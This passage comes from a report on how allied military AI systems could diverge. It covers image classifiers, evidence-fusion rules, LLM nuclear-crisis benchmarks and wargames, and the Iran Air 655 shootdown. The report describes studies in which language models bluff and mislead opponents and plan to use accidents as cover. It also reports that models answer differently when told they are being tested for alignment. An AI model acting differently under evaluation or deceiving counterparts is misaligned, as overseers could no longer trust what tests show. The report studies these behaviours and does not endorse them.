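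The researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, changing only the random seed. Each copy was about 75.9% accurate on ordinary test photographs. The researchers also further trained BiT, a larger model that had already learned from a huge image collection, 30 times with different random choices. They tested all the copies on ObjectNet, a set of photographs that show familiar objects in varied settings and positions. For the same classes of object, the average pair of ResNet copies disagreed on 24.5% of ordinary photographs and 50.9% of ObjectNet photographs. For BiT, disagreement rose from 9.4% to 25.3%.

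Heavy pixelation cut the ResNet copies' average accuracy to 19.7% and widened the typical gap between a copy and that average from 0.1 to 2.4 percentage points. Scores on ordinary photographs did little to predict which copies would be most accurate on pixelated ones. Two allies could each choose the top performer on a standard test and end up with models that behave quite differently in smoke or snow.

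A medical test in the same paper is closer to the problem of a new military sensor. It used ten models that detected eye disease in photographs of the retina and differed only in the random start of their last training stage. On the four camera types in the training data, two of the models had almost the same calibration, meaning that their scores matched the true frequency of disease about equally well. On a fifth camera type, their calibration differed markedly. A radar upgrade or a new drone camera might make two military classifiers diverge in the same way, without either state having seen any sign of it beforehand.

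States may also test their systems in different places. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical weapon whose developers train it on many kinds of terrain but validate it only in temperate Europe. Repeated tuning for Europe could make it perform worse in the tropics, even though its training data included them. No binding standard governs how states validate military AI, so two allies' systems could be reliable in different regions.

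It would help to know in advance which images the models will disagree on. *Predicting Multi-View Rashomon Representation* (2026) tests whether a program can predict how much a group of image models will differ in their internal representation of a picture. The correlation between predicted and measured disagreement was 0.726 with light noise but only 0.394 with the heaviest noise, so a warning system based on this method would be least reliable on the noisiest images.

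None of these experiments used radar or sonar. They show that identical training can produce models that disagree, but their percentages are not estimates for air defence.

### Different rules for combining reports

As the example of Dempster's rule and PCR1 showed, two forces can also merge reports differently. In *Approaches to Multisensor Data Fusion*, Peri (2001) compared Bayesian and Dempster-Shafer methods at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, as part of a project for the US Navy's research office. If a radar emission could come from any of three aircraft types, a Bayesian system divides its belief equally among the three, while a Dempster-Shafer system assigns the belief to the group as a whole and leaves open how to divide it.

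Peri's test had four types of target, each with two operating modes, and four combinations of true and expected signal patterns. After five observations, the Bayesian classifier was right 70% of the time on average, against 58% for Dempster-Shafer. But its accuracy varied more across the four combinations, with a spread of 36 percentage points against 19 for Dempster-Shafer. With another way of assigning belief, the two methods did equally well when the expected patterns matched the true ones. These averages don't show how often the two methods assigned different types to the same target. Peri calls the data simplistic and says the true signal patterns are poorly documented.

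Allies have made different choices here. Canada's navy had a warning system, CANEWS 2, that used Dempster-Shafer theory, while NATO's standard process for combining identity evidence is Bayesian.

Martin and Osswald (2008), in *A new generalization of the proportional conflict redistribution rule*, generated random beliefs for two or three sources and combined them using both simple multiplication, which gives the same leading category as Dempster's rule, and proportional conflict redistribution (PCR). With two sources and two categories, the leading category differed between the two methods in only 0.61% of cases. With six categories, as in NATO's scheme, it differed in 14.55% of cases for two sources and 21.98% for three.

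Random beliefs probably conflict more than reports from good sensors do, and most of the changes occurred when conflict was strong, so the real figure could be much lower. But the rate was still rising at seven categories, the most tested, and a system that names aircraft types has far more categories than that. A simulation in *Adaptative combination rule and proportional conflict redistribution rule for information fusion* had 135 possible targets.

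Martin and Osswald also show that the order in which reports are combined can change the result. Suppose one sensor is certain that an object is type A and two others are certain that it is type B. If a system using a PCR rule merges A with one B report and then adds the second B, type B wins clearly. If it merges the two B reports first, the result is an even split between A and B. Two allies with the same software could disagree because one message arrived late over a data link.

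### One aircraft under six rules

*Fusion of Identification Information from ESM Sensors and Radars* compares Dempster's rule with six PCR rules in simulations. In one scenario the aircraft is friendly, and two sensors try to identify it from its radar emissions. The first always reports 0.7 for friend and 0.3 for unknown. The second is wrong in a fifth of its reports, and then gives 0.6 to hostile, 0.2 to suspect and 0.1 each to neutral and unknown. The paper also suggests a minimum belief for declaring an identity, which is 0.37 under PCR1 and 0.45 under PCR3, PCR4 and PCR5. Its formulas give these results when the first sensor's report meets a single wrong report from the second:

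| Rule | Friend | Hostile | Unknown | Declared identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster's | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | Unknown |
| PCR1 and PCR2 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.22 | None |
| PCR3 and PCR4 | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.19 | None |
| PCR5 and PCR6 | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.16 | Friend |

Under Dempster's rule, a single bad report cancels all the evidence that the aircraft is friendly, because unknown is the only category that both sensors give some belief. Unlike PCR1, PCR3 to PCR6 treat each conflict separately, so friend and hostile share only the belief on which those two conflict. All the PCR rules rank friend first, but under the suggested minimums only PCR5 and PCR6 declare the aircraft friendly.

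The gap widens when wrong reports come in a burst. In runs with randomly timed errors, many of the errors came close together in the middle. PCR1 and PCR3 then gave the most belief to the wrong identity, while PCR4, PCR5 and PCR6 did not.

A common rule would remove these differences, but not one that arises earlier, in the sensors' database. The database includes a "geopolitical list" that marks each country as friendly, hostile or neutral. Two states can match an emission to the same aircraft from the same country and still label it differently because their lists reflect different foreign policies.

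### Changing targets and crossing tracks

Rules for combining evidence also differ in how quickly they discard old evidence. In *Target Type Tracking with PCR5 and Dempster's rules*, Dezert, Smarandache and colleagues simulated a cargo plane and a fighter so close together that the radar showed a single track. A classifier that was right 95% of the time mostly observed the cargo plane, but switched to the fighter for 20, 10 and 5 seconds. Dempster's rule and PCR5 received the same sequence of classifications. Dempster's rule took about 18 seconds to register the first switch and missed the fighter for most of the time it was in view, while PCR5 registered each switch quickly.

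In this set-up, Dempster's rule gives every past classification equal weight, so after ten reports of "cargo" it needs eleven of "fighter" to change its answer. PCR5 changes after two "fighter" reports in a row, even if it had rated "cargo" as almost certain. If two allies used different rules on the same data, one's screen would show a fighter for several seconds while the other's still showed a cargo plane. PCR5 did better because the target really changed. With a lone cargo plane, two false "fighter" reports in a row would make PCR5 give the wrong answer but would hardly affect Dempster's rule.

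Systems also need a policy for two tracks that cross so closely that nobody can tell them apart afterwards. Farrell (2022), in *A Transferable Belief Model Approach to Combat Identification*, gives an example in which the system assigns 90% belief to each track's identity before they cross. Some systems then mark both as unknown. Others keep the old labels, which now have an even chance of being wrong. Farrell's method gives each track 82% belief in "one of these two" and 9% in each identity. If one aircraft was an adversary and the other a civilian, allies using these three policies would each display them differently.

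The rules differ most when the true answer may be missing from the list. Farrell uses a standard medical example in which one doctor is 99% sure of migraine, another is 99% sure of allergies, and each allows 1% for a stroke. Bayesian and Dempster-Shafer methods both conclude that the patient is certainly having a stroke, because it is the only diagnosis that neither doctor excluded. Farrell's method gives stroke 0.01% and assigns the other 99.99% to something that neither doctor considered. *Proportional Conflict Redistribution Rules for Information Fusion* reports a version with 90% and 10%, in which PCR5 gives 48.6% to each doctor's preferred diagnosis and 2.8% to the third. The same problem arises when an air defence system detects a drone that isn't in its library.

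### Shared errors

Disagreement between systems can warn of an error only if they don't all make it. *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers* (2025) measures shared errors with "average wrong agreement", the fraction of comparisons in which two models give the same wrong answer. In its worked example, five models classify three images, for a total of 30 pairwise comparisons. Both models in a pair give the same wrong answer in 12 comparisons (40%) and different wrong answers in another seven.

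The results of D'Amour and colleagues allow a minimum estimate for real models. On ObjectNet, pairs of ResNet copies agreed on 49.1% of the photographs, but each copy was right on only 25.9%. They must therefore have given the same wrong answer on at least 23.2%. BiT copies agreed on 74.7% and were right on 52.0%, so they shared a wrong answer on at least 22.7%. The BiT copies disagreed half as often as the ResNet copies, yet the minimum for shared errors hardly moved. When a ResNet copy was wrong, another copy repeated its error at least 31% of the time. For BiT the figure was at least 47%, perhaps because all the copies grew from one pretrained model. (Some of these errors may come from ambiguous photographs, on which people would also disagree.)

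Low disagreement between classifiers is therefore weak evidence that they are accurate. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) cites a result that independently trained models disagree about as often as each of them errs. The copies in the 2020 experiment disagreed less often than they erred. The ResNet copies misclassified 24% of ordinary photographs and disagreed on 16%, while the BiT copies misclassified 14% and disagreed on 6%. A commander who used the BiT copies' disagreement rate to estimate their error rate would have underestimated it by more than half.

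All these copies came from one team, so they can't show how often models from different developers fail together. But D'Amour and colleagues note that several language products build on the same public models, and Simmons-Edler and colleagues say that many military systems rely on models and tools from civilian research. Two states that adapt the same public model could inherit the same weaknesses without cooperating.

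A second system's flag is weaker evidence of an attack when the two systems share errors. In the earlier example of two systems with independent errors, a second flag raised the chance of an attack from 27% to 87%. If the second system repeats half of the first one's false alarms, a second flag raises the chance to only about 40%. If both forces run the same model on the same data, the chance stays at 27%.

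Allies that adopted one common model would have fewer chances to misread each other, but they could all mistake the same airliner for a threat and fire on it. An opponent who learned to fool the model would fool every ally at once. Separate models that exchange predictions might preserve some of the benefit of a common model. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) describes research in which two models, or a model and a person, briefly exchange information and settle on a prediction more accurate than either could make alone. The exchange can't correct an error that both share.

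### Comparing national systems

No public test compares two states' fielded systems directly, because their classifiers and threat libraries are secret. Allies could run such a test without revealing either if each classified the same recordings on its own equipment and shared only the answers. *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (2026), a comparison of eight image models, provides a suitable measure. For each image, it divides the disagreement between model families by the disagreement within them. If each ally's software versions counted as a family, a ratio above one would mean that answers differed more between allies than between versions of the same ally's software.

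The test results would be sensitive too, because a list of the recordings that two allies' systems classified differently would show an opponent which signals to imitate to make the allies reach different conclusions.

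## Crisis simulations with language models and human players

In crisis simulations, researchers give language models or people a written crisis scenario and record what they choose. Classifier tests end with a label, so they can't show what a commander would do with it or how a rival would interpret the response. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington has complained that nobody had explored claims about AI and instability beyond the literature, which crisis simulations try to do.

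Armed forces have begun to build language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, into decision support systems. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) lists American examples, including Defense Llama, which Scale AI adapted from Meta's Llama 3 for military planning, and Thunderforge, a planning system for the US commands in Europe and the Indo-Pacific.

In these studies the models receive descriptions of events instead of sensor data. A description might include an aircraft's approach and its identity, so two models can't diverge by filtering or classifying its radar echo differently. The simulations can show only how much force each model recommends given these facts.

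### Eight models and the same nuclear questions

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models for advice on nuclear policy. Four were American (Claude, Gemini, GPT and Llama) and four were Chinese (DeepSeek, ERNIE, GLM and Qwen). The researchers work at CSIS and at Scale AI, which has a commercial interest in military AI.

Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios based on research about real crises, leaving out details that would identify a particular case. They then varied which state the model advised and added sentences such as a warning that the state's survival was at stake, which produced 9,514 prompts. Each model answered every prompt five times, for 380,560 responses across all models.

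In the 76 escalation scenarios, the model advises a nuclear-armed state and has five options: no escalation, a threat of conventional force, use of conventional force, a nuclear threat, or nuclear use. The scenarios have no correct answer, so the benchmark measures only which options models choose. ERNIE chose one of the two nuclear options in 8% of its answers and GLM in 23%. Nearly all of these were threats, and every model chose nuclear use less than 2% of the time.

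The researchers compared the eight models in pairs, 28 in all. To check whether two models really differed, they shuffled the models' names among the answers to each scenario 10,000 times and counted how often this produced a gap at least as large as the real one.

| Domain | What the state must decide | Pairs of models that differ significantly | Prompts on which all five runs agree |
|---|---|---|---|
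| Escalation | How far to escalate | 27 | 43% |
| Arms control | Whether to cooperate with a nuclear agreement | 10 | 65% |
| Non-proliferation | How strongly to oppose another state's nuclear programme | 5 | 63% |
| Proliferation | Whether to seek nuclear weapons | 0 | 99% |

The models agreed on proliferation, almost always advising against seeking nuclear weapons. But a model that was restrained in one domain was not always restrained in another. Claude, for example, was among the least forceful models in a crisis but refused to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven.

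The two models at the extremes on escalation, ERNIE and GLM, are both Chinese, so an American analyst who knew only that Beijing's advisers used a Chinese model could not have guessed which kind of advice they were getting. Jensen and colleagues decline to attribute the differences between models to the developers' countries. An analyst who assumed ERNIE's rate when Beijing was using GLM would expect about a third as many nuclear threats as GLM recommended. State A made the same mistake about State B's radar when it used the wrong rate for innocent lock-ons.

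Each model also differed from itself. The researchers set the "temperature", which controls how much randomness goes into a model's output, to 1, and they reordered the options for every run. All five runs agreed on 43% of escalation prompts, and at least four agreed on 67%. If two allies each put the same question to the same model once, these figures imply that they would receive different answers at least 29% of the time. (When the runs split four to one, 4 of the 10 possible pairs disagree. In any more even split, at least 6 do.)

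On 24% of escalation prompts, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Two runs of the same model would therefore disagree on whether to choose a nuclear option about 10% to 14% of the time. DeepSeek mixed nuclear and non-nuclear answers most often, on 42% of prompts, and Gemini least often, on 13%. So two allies that adopted a common model would also have to reduce its randomness or compare many runs to get the same advice.

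The advice also changed with the name of the state. Averaged across models, the share of nuclear answers was 31% for North Korea and 10% for the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this a bias, since states have different nuclear doctrines and some threaten early nuclear use. In a sample the researchers reviewed by hand, a quarter of the responses written for China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first.

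An earlier CSIS benchmark produced almost the opposite result. Across 400 foreign-policy scenarios, the seven models tested were most aggressive when they advised the United States or Britain, as Elbaum and Panter recount in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025). The two benchmarks scored different kinds of force and used different models, so they don't strictly contradict each other. But neither gives a rival a dependable rule for predicting how a language model advising Washington will behave.

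The fixed menu leaves out steps governments take to prevent misunderstandings, such as sending a private message, consulting an ally or asking for more information. When the researchers added "none of the above" to a small sample of escalation prompts, models chose it in 12 of 64 responses. The benchmark therefore shows that models differ in their first move, but not whether they would check their interpretation before acting.

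The benchmark also does not test fielded systems. A military version would have its own instructions, documents and tools, and Jensen and colleagues say it could behave differently. Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) says that AI should not make nuclear decisions, and most nuclear-armed states have promised to keep humans in control of them. The benchmark is relevant to the options an adviser might present to those humans.

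Models also differ in the targets they choose. Drinkall ran 90 simulated conflicts with three models. Llama 3.1 chose an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation, and Gemini 2.5 chose 0.90. An opponent might interpret the higher number of strikes as a deliberate policy of terror, when the difference came from the choice of software.

### Orders, settings and goals

A language model would receive shared rules of engagement as text, and models can respond to the same text differently. Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, had three models simulate teams of American officials in a crisis near Taiwan, where a US carrier group faced many small Chinese militia vessels. The teams recommended rules of engagement to the president. The researchers ran the simulation with and without a list of the president's priorities, which were, in order, to protect American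 service members, limit damage to the carrier group and avoid escalation.

Adding the ranked list of priorities made GPT-3.5 recommend firing on the Chinese vessels more often and rely more on a new AI weapon. It made GPT-4 less likely to choose two orders to hold fire, but no more likely to choose anything else. With GPT-4o, only one of those orders became less likely. All three models are now obsolete, but the experiment shows a weakness in the idea of common instructions. The list doesn't specify how much risk to the ships is worth how much risk of escalation, so each model's decision threshold depends on how it weighs the two. Two allies could therefore give identical orders to different models and end up with different rules of engagement.

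Small technical settings also matter. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) set up a game in which language models played eight fictional nations, choosing from 27 actions each day for two weeks. All five models escalated unpredictably. Elbaum and Panter reran the game with Mistral-7B, a small, freely available model, to test how easily a user could reduce its escalation.

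Elbaum and Panter ran ten simulations for each setting. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.01 cut the average escalation score by 48%. Telling the model to write down private thoughts about de-escalation before it acted cut the score by 57%, while a 50-word summary of research on escalation cut it by only 8%. They conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their results also show that one added instruction, which a rival would have no way to see, could make two states with identical software behave very differently. However, every nation in their game had the same setting, so they did not test how models with different settings would interact.

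The models' goals may matter even more. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, describe three versions of a crisis that they ran at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. Two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, have a bitter border dispute. The models found a way out of the crisis when they set their own aims, even after Red received new tactical nuclear weapons, but they used nuclear weapons when the researchers told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms.

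League and Dawson suggest that escalation may come from the goals a game assigns rather than from the model, but they ran each version only a few times and present this as a hypothesis. Other analysts blame training texts that contain far more about coercion than about compromise. If League and Dawson are right, sharing a model would do little to help two states that had given it different objectives. They also warn that repeating a game with one model cannot reveal that model's bias, because the same bias would affect every run.

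Language is another possible source of divergence, because national systems may well work in national languages. Jensen and colleagues tested only English prompts, but they cite a study in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when told to reason in Japanese. *The Shibboleth Effect* (2026) used a fictional maritime crisis modelled on the disputes in the Eastern Mediterranean, with ten games in English and ten in Turkish. Six models each played a different actor and kept the same role in every game, so the design can't separate the effect of the model from the effect of the role.

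Two governments might try to reassure each other by exchanging safety test results, but a model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models to rate, from 0 to 100, their willingness to start a war. The prompts varied five facts: the chance of success, domestic support, civilian deaths, military deaths and economic cost. Half of the prompts began with an extra sentence telling the model that it was being tested for alignment with human values.

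That sentence lowered the average rating from about 21 to 7. Ratings from all 20 models fell by about 5 points or more, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's fell from 27 to almost zero. The chance of success had the largest effect on the answer for 17 of the models without the sentence, but when it was included, civilian deaths had the largest effect for 12 of them, mainly because the chance of success and domestic support lost influence.

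Chupilkin does not claim that the models were deceptive, and the experiment used one unusually blunt sentence. But a state that relied on a rival's published test scores could misjudge the rival's threshold, even if the rival reported the scores honestly. The state would learn more from tests whose purpose wasn't obvious to the models and that showed how their answers changed with the facts.

### Different models on opposite sides

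In the games run by Rivera and colleagues, a single model played all eight nations, and Elbaum and Panter kept that arrangement. Such games show how a model behaves among copies of itself, so they cannot reveal a mismatch between two national systems. A language model also summarized each day's events for the next day's prompts, which left the nations little chance to disagree about what had happened. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, sees a wider danger in this practice, because a model's language then determines both what an actor attempts and what counts as having occurred. Matlin argues that no such wargame should inform policy or crisis response without a safety case that outsiders can audit.

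Kenneth Payne of King's College London put different models on opposite sides in *AI Arms and Influence*. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

Each turn, the model assessed the crisis and its opponent, forecast the opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action. The signal and the action did not have to match, so a model could bluff. Both sides acted at the same time, choosing from 30 actions that ranged from total surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models saw only verbal descriptions of the actions, which Payne scored on a hidden scale. Major conventional operations counted as 80, nuclear signalling began at 125, tactical nuclear use began at 450 and strategic nuclear war was 1,000.

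| Model | Signals that matched its actions | Average error in forecasts (open-ended games) | Overall tendency of its forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72–75% | 85 points | Almost no bias |
| GPT-5.2 | 72–75% | 97 points | Expected too little aggression |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 149 points | Expected too much aggression |

Payne calls the forecasts generally accurate, but the steps on the scale are uneven, and a forecast that is off by 85 points can miss the change from conventional fighting to nuclear signalling.

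Claude's signals matched its actions 84% of the time when the action was mild. When it chose a more aggressive action, it usually went further than it had announced. Payne reads this as a strategy of building trust and then exploiting it. Some of the pattern would appear without any strategy, because grouping turns by the severity of the action puts most of the turns where Claude exceeded its signal in the severe group. An opponent can't group turns this way because it sees the signal before the action.

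GPT-5.2 described the gaps between Claude's signals and its actions as incompetence, writing that Claude either could not anticipate how its choices would look or "cannot reliably control their own escalation pathway". Payne calls this projection, because GPT-5.2 mostly did what it announced and did not account for an opponent that might exceed its signals on purpose. GPT-5.2 also described Gemini as erratic. Gemini did play erratically, but the description came partly from a leadership profile included in the game.

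Claude, in turn, took GPT-5.2's restraint for weakness. On turn 11 of a 12-turn game it was close to winning, Claude wrote that GPT-5.2's failure to carry out a nuclear threat suggested its resolve "may be cracking", and forecast a nuclear demonstration. GPT-5.2 instead threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won. Gemini made the same kind of mistake in two other games, citing GPT-5.2's earlier bluffs just before a nuclear attack. Deadlines seem to explain much of this. GPT-5.2's median peak on the scale was 175 in open-ended games and 900 in games with a time limit, so what its opponents learned early in a game was no longer true near the end. But Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed.

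Some of these surprises are successful deception rather than miscommunication. When a model signals a mild step to mislead its rival and the rival believes it, the message has had its intended effect. GPT-5.2 interpreted one choice as poor control, which does count as miscommunication if Payne is right that the choice was deliberate. The main evidence that it was deliberate is the models' own written reasoning, but Chupilkin cites research showing that such explanations can omit what influenced an answer.

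The clearest cases of miscommunication come from accidents that Payne built into the game. Occasionally the simulation replaced a model's chosen action with a more aggressive one and informed only that model. Its opponent saw the action but could not tell that it was accidental. Such accidents occurred in 86% of games. Both of the strategic nuclear wars that GPT-5.2 started were such accidents, although it had already chosen extreme nuclear steps.

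The models also described advantages in leaving the misunderstanding uncorrected. In one game, Claude wrote that an accident could provide cover for a deliberate nuclear move. Gemini planned to exploit the reputation for recklessness that an accident had given it. A hotline helps after an accident only if the side responsible wants to explain what happened.

Games between two copies of the same model still reached the nuclear level, on turn 4 for Claude, turn 1 for Gemini and turn 6 for GPT-5.2. One game per model is too few to show whether copies understand each other better than different models do.

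The games also show that a test with single questions may reveal little about how a model behaves over a whole crisis. GPT-5.2 chose nuclear use in less than 2% of its escalation answers in the Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark, but it crossed the threshold for tactical nuclear use in 64% of its games in Payne's tournament. The number of turns can explain only part of this gap, because even a 2% chance on every turn would lead to nuclear use in only about 27% of games of average length. The rest probably reflects the different menus of options, the assigned roles and the pressure of an opponent who also escalates.

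GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models, and Payne attributes the losses to its predictable restraint. This complicates Elbaum and Panter's remedy, because a state that made its own model more restrained while its rival did not might invite more pressure. That risk would be an argument for states to adopt such settings jointly. But four games are weak evidence for it, and winning a simulated nuclear crisis is a poor measure of whether a model gives good advice.

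*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) used a much simpler game to test whether messages reduce conflict. Each turn, every model either attacks or does nothing, and the first attack ends the game. When the models could send public messages, conflict fell to 42.5% of games. The drop came mostly from fewer games in which several sides attacked at once, and a disproportionate share of the remaining wars had a single attacker. Messages may therefore reduce the fear that leads both sides to strike first but still leave a trusting player exposed to one that attacks anyway.

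### Human players and automated forces

Human wargames are closer to a situation in which people command machines and try to interpret the enemy's. In the RAND wargame of 2020, China was the dominant power in its region, the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it, and all of them had autonomous systems. RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), an interview with the lead researcher, Yuna Wong, reports that the conflict escalated until people died in the game, and that the first deaths changed the mood of play. The designers had wondered whether robots might destroy each other without anyone much caring.

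Wong says the machines escalated in ways that the humans did not expect and could not manage. The players failed to predict machines, possibly including their own, but they did not necessarily misread a rival's intentions. RAND also concluded that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones, although replacing crewed forces with uncrewed ones may not look like a weaker commitment to an ally. These findings come from a single game, so they can suggest how things might go wrong but not how often. RAND published two further experiments that year in *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues, 2020), which studied how well AI-enabled vehicles fight, not how an enemy interprets them.

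Lamparth and colleagues' Taiwan crisis game was first played by people, with a much larger sample of 214 national security experts in 48 teams. The researchers told some teams that the new AI weapon was highly accurate and others that it was less so, and they also varied how well trained its crew was. Neither accuracy nor training measurably affected the teams' choices. With roughly 24 teams at each level of accuracy, the experiment could have missed a modest effect, but the result suggests that publishing accuracy figures might do little to change how people use or judge such a weapon.

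In the second half of the game, the president uses the weapon regardless of the team's advice, and it misfires and kills members of the Chinese militia. The researchers then told each team either that China was trying to escalate or that it was trying to preserve the status quo, and this changed the teams' responses. Players evidently consider a rival's intentions when told what they are, but in a real crisis they would have to infer them. No team played China, so the game could not show whether Beijing would have believed the killings were ordered.

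GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the game's 21 actions about as often as the teams of human experts did, while GPT-4 matched them on 10 and GPT-4o on 9. The simulated teams behaved much the same even when the researchers described their members as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths. A government that used such a model to predict how a particular rival leadership would react could therefore mistake the model's default behaviour for that leadership's likely response.

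The Hoover Institution at Stanford University has continued to run games on this theme. *AI GONE AWRY Game* (Schneider, Lamparth and Trinkunas) records a series that ran from August 2023 to November 2024. The journalist Joshua Keating played a Chinese military leader in a later game, in autumn 2025, and described it in *How AI could make wars go nuclear* (Vox, 2026). He agreed not to name or quote the other players. Players in the game had to decide whether to switch on an AI system that would coordinate the defences of Chinese ships. The system had reached 95% accuracy in tests.

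Every group required a human to approve each shot and kept that rule at every level of danger. Keating writes that the system malfunctioned anyway and killed American troops, and that the United States then began joint patrols with Taiwan's navy. The players had meant to be cautious, but the Americans could observe only the attack, not the settings inside the players' system. The game's script dictated these events, so they illustrate how a misreading could arise but not how likely it is.

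A game at George Mason University in December 2023 allowed a more direct comparison. The National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024) describes how a human team playing China faced two American security councils, one human and one run by AI, and responded to each separately. Researchers can use this design to test whether the same opponent escalates differently against a machine, but one run cannot separate the effect of AI from ordinary differences between two groups of advisers.

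None of these human games gave two different national AI systems the same sensor data and then asked each side what it had meant and what it thought the other had meant. Researchers would need such a record to tell a misread signal from a correct reading of a real threat.

CNAS and Hoover also used a tabletop game to examine rules for uncrewed ships and aircraft. Breaking Defense reported that the expert players thought the United States and its allies should adopt new safety protocols even if China refused them or agreed and then broke them. The players expected the protocols to reduce accidents and escalation driven by algorithms. The lock-on model offers some support for adopting protocols without China, because each alarm is more informative when false alarms are rarer, provided the rival knows that false alarms have become rarer.

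## Accident investigations from air defence

Accident investigators can sometimes use radar recordings, wreckage and sworn testimony to reconstruct what each crew saw, what it thought the signal meant, and what the other aircraft was doing. The wargames recorded none of this. Five cases between 1988 and 2026 are especially useful because in each one a crew fired on an aircraft that another unit had identified, or could have identified, as harmless. The public record is detailed for the first two cases and thin for the most recent.

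### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air flight 655 near the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The Airbus was flying a scheduled route from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai, and the cruiser was fighting Iranian gunboats beneath that route. The frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, was tracking the same aircraft, and its captain, David Carlson, decided it was not a threat.

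The two ships belonged to the same navy and followed the same rules of engagement. They also shared tracks over Link 11, an older tactical data link, so Carlson had almost the same information as the captain of the Vincennes, Will Rogers, according to an account the U.S. Naval Institute published five years after the incident.

The crew of the Vincennes misidentified the airliner within moments of its take-off. *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), a history by the director of the US Navy's historical office, explains that the cruiser picked up a military IFF code, most likely from an F-14 fighter parked at Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airport. An operator attached that code to the airliner. The Vincennes also received the airliner's civilian code, but Iranian military aircraft were known to send both, so the officer in charge of air defence saw no contradiction. A sailor looked for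 the flight in the published schedule and reported that there was none. The search was harder because the flight was 27 minutes late, Dubai was in a different time zone, and the room was dark.

Carlson checked the label "F-14" that he had received from the Vincennes. The aircraft was slow, climbing and emitting no radar signals, and he knew of no case in which an F-14 had attacked a ship. It had not answered the radio, so he ordered his crew to point a missile-guidance radar at it. Iranian military pilots usually turned for home when their equipment warned them of such a radar, but this aircraft kept going.

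Rogers had announced that he would shoot if the aircraft did not change course. It held its course, which Rogers took as a sign of attack. Carlson thought an airliner was more likely to do this, because airliners have no such warning equipment.

The two captains also started with different expectations. Rogers believed that gunboats and an aircraft were attacking him together. American intelligence had no evidence that Iran had fitted its F-14s with weapons for attacking ships, but considered it possible. The shared rules of engagement let both captains fire before an enemy did, but did not specify how likely an attack had to be.

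Carlson never sent his conclusion to the Vincennes. He assumed that a cruiser with the Aegis system and an intelligence team on board had better information, and recalled thinking, "He must know something I don't know." Specialists on the Sides recognised the airliner's civilian code at almost the moment the missiles left the cruiser. On the Vincennes itself, a lieutenant standing behind Rogers had warned about two minutes earlier that the contact was possibly a commercial aircraft. So there was disagreement both between the ships and within one of them, but the data link had carried only the label. (Carlson gave this account in 1992 as an open critic of Rogers, and hindsight may have sharpened it. But he also blamed himself for not speaking up.)

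#### The reassigned track number

Every track on a data link has a number, so that crews on different ships can be sure they mean the same aircraft. The Vincennes first gave the airliner the number 4474, while the Sides gave it 4131. The link merged the two tracks, keeping 4131 and dropping 4474. The number 4474 was then reassigned to a US Navy jet descending towards its carrier, far away over the Gulf of Oman.

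When Rogers asked about track 4474, his crew told him that it was descending at 450 knots. That was correct for the other jet, but the airliner was climbing, as the cruiser's own radar showed.

According to Rogers, the destroyer USS Spruance had entered the distant jet as 4474 and passed it to a British ship, HMS Manchester, from which it reached the Vincennes by automatic exchange. If so, ships of two nations successfully exchanged data in a compatible format, but this helped to mislead the crew because they had not noticed that 4474 now referred to a different aircraft.

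How much this mattered is disputed. The U.S. Naval Institute article argues that the number cannot have caused Rogers's initial decision, because by his own account it reappeared when the airliner was 20 miles away, and he had decided to shoot before then. But he did not fire until the airliner, flying roughly six miles a minute, was about 11 miles away. That left about 90 seconds in which a correct answer might have changed his mind. The wrong number probably strengthened a decision he had already made.

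It also can't explain all the reports that the aircraft was diving. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the official investigation, found that several operators had described a descent while the recorded data showed a continuous climb. He attributed this to "scenario fulfillment", or unconsciously making the evidence fit what they expected. The Aegis computer had tracked the airliner correctly, but people assigned its identity and ordered the launch.

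#### Which standards might have helped

The Vincennes and the Sides already shared a national standard, and it did not settle their disagreement. Narrower rules might have helped. For example, the data link could have waited an hour before reusing a dropped track number, or the Navy could have required any ship that doubted a shared label to report its doubt. The second rule would have been harder to follow during a battle, though Carlson's report could have been a single sentence.

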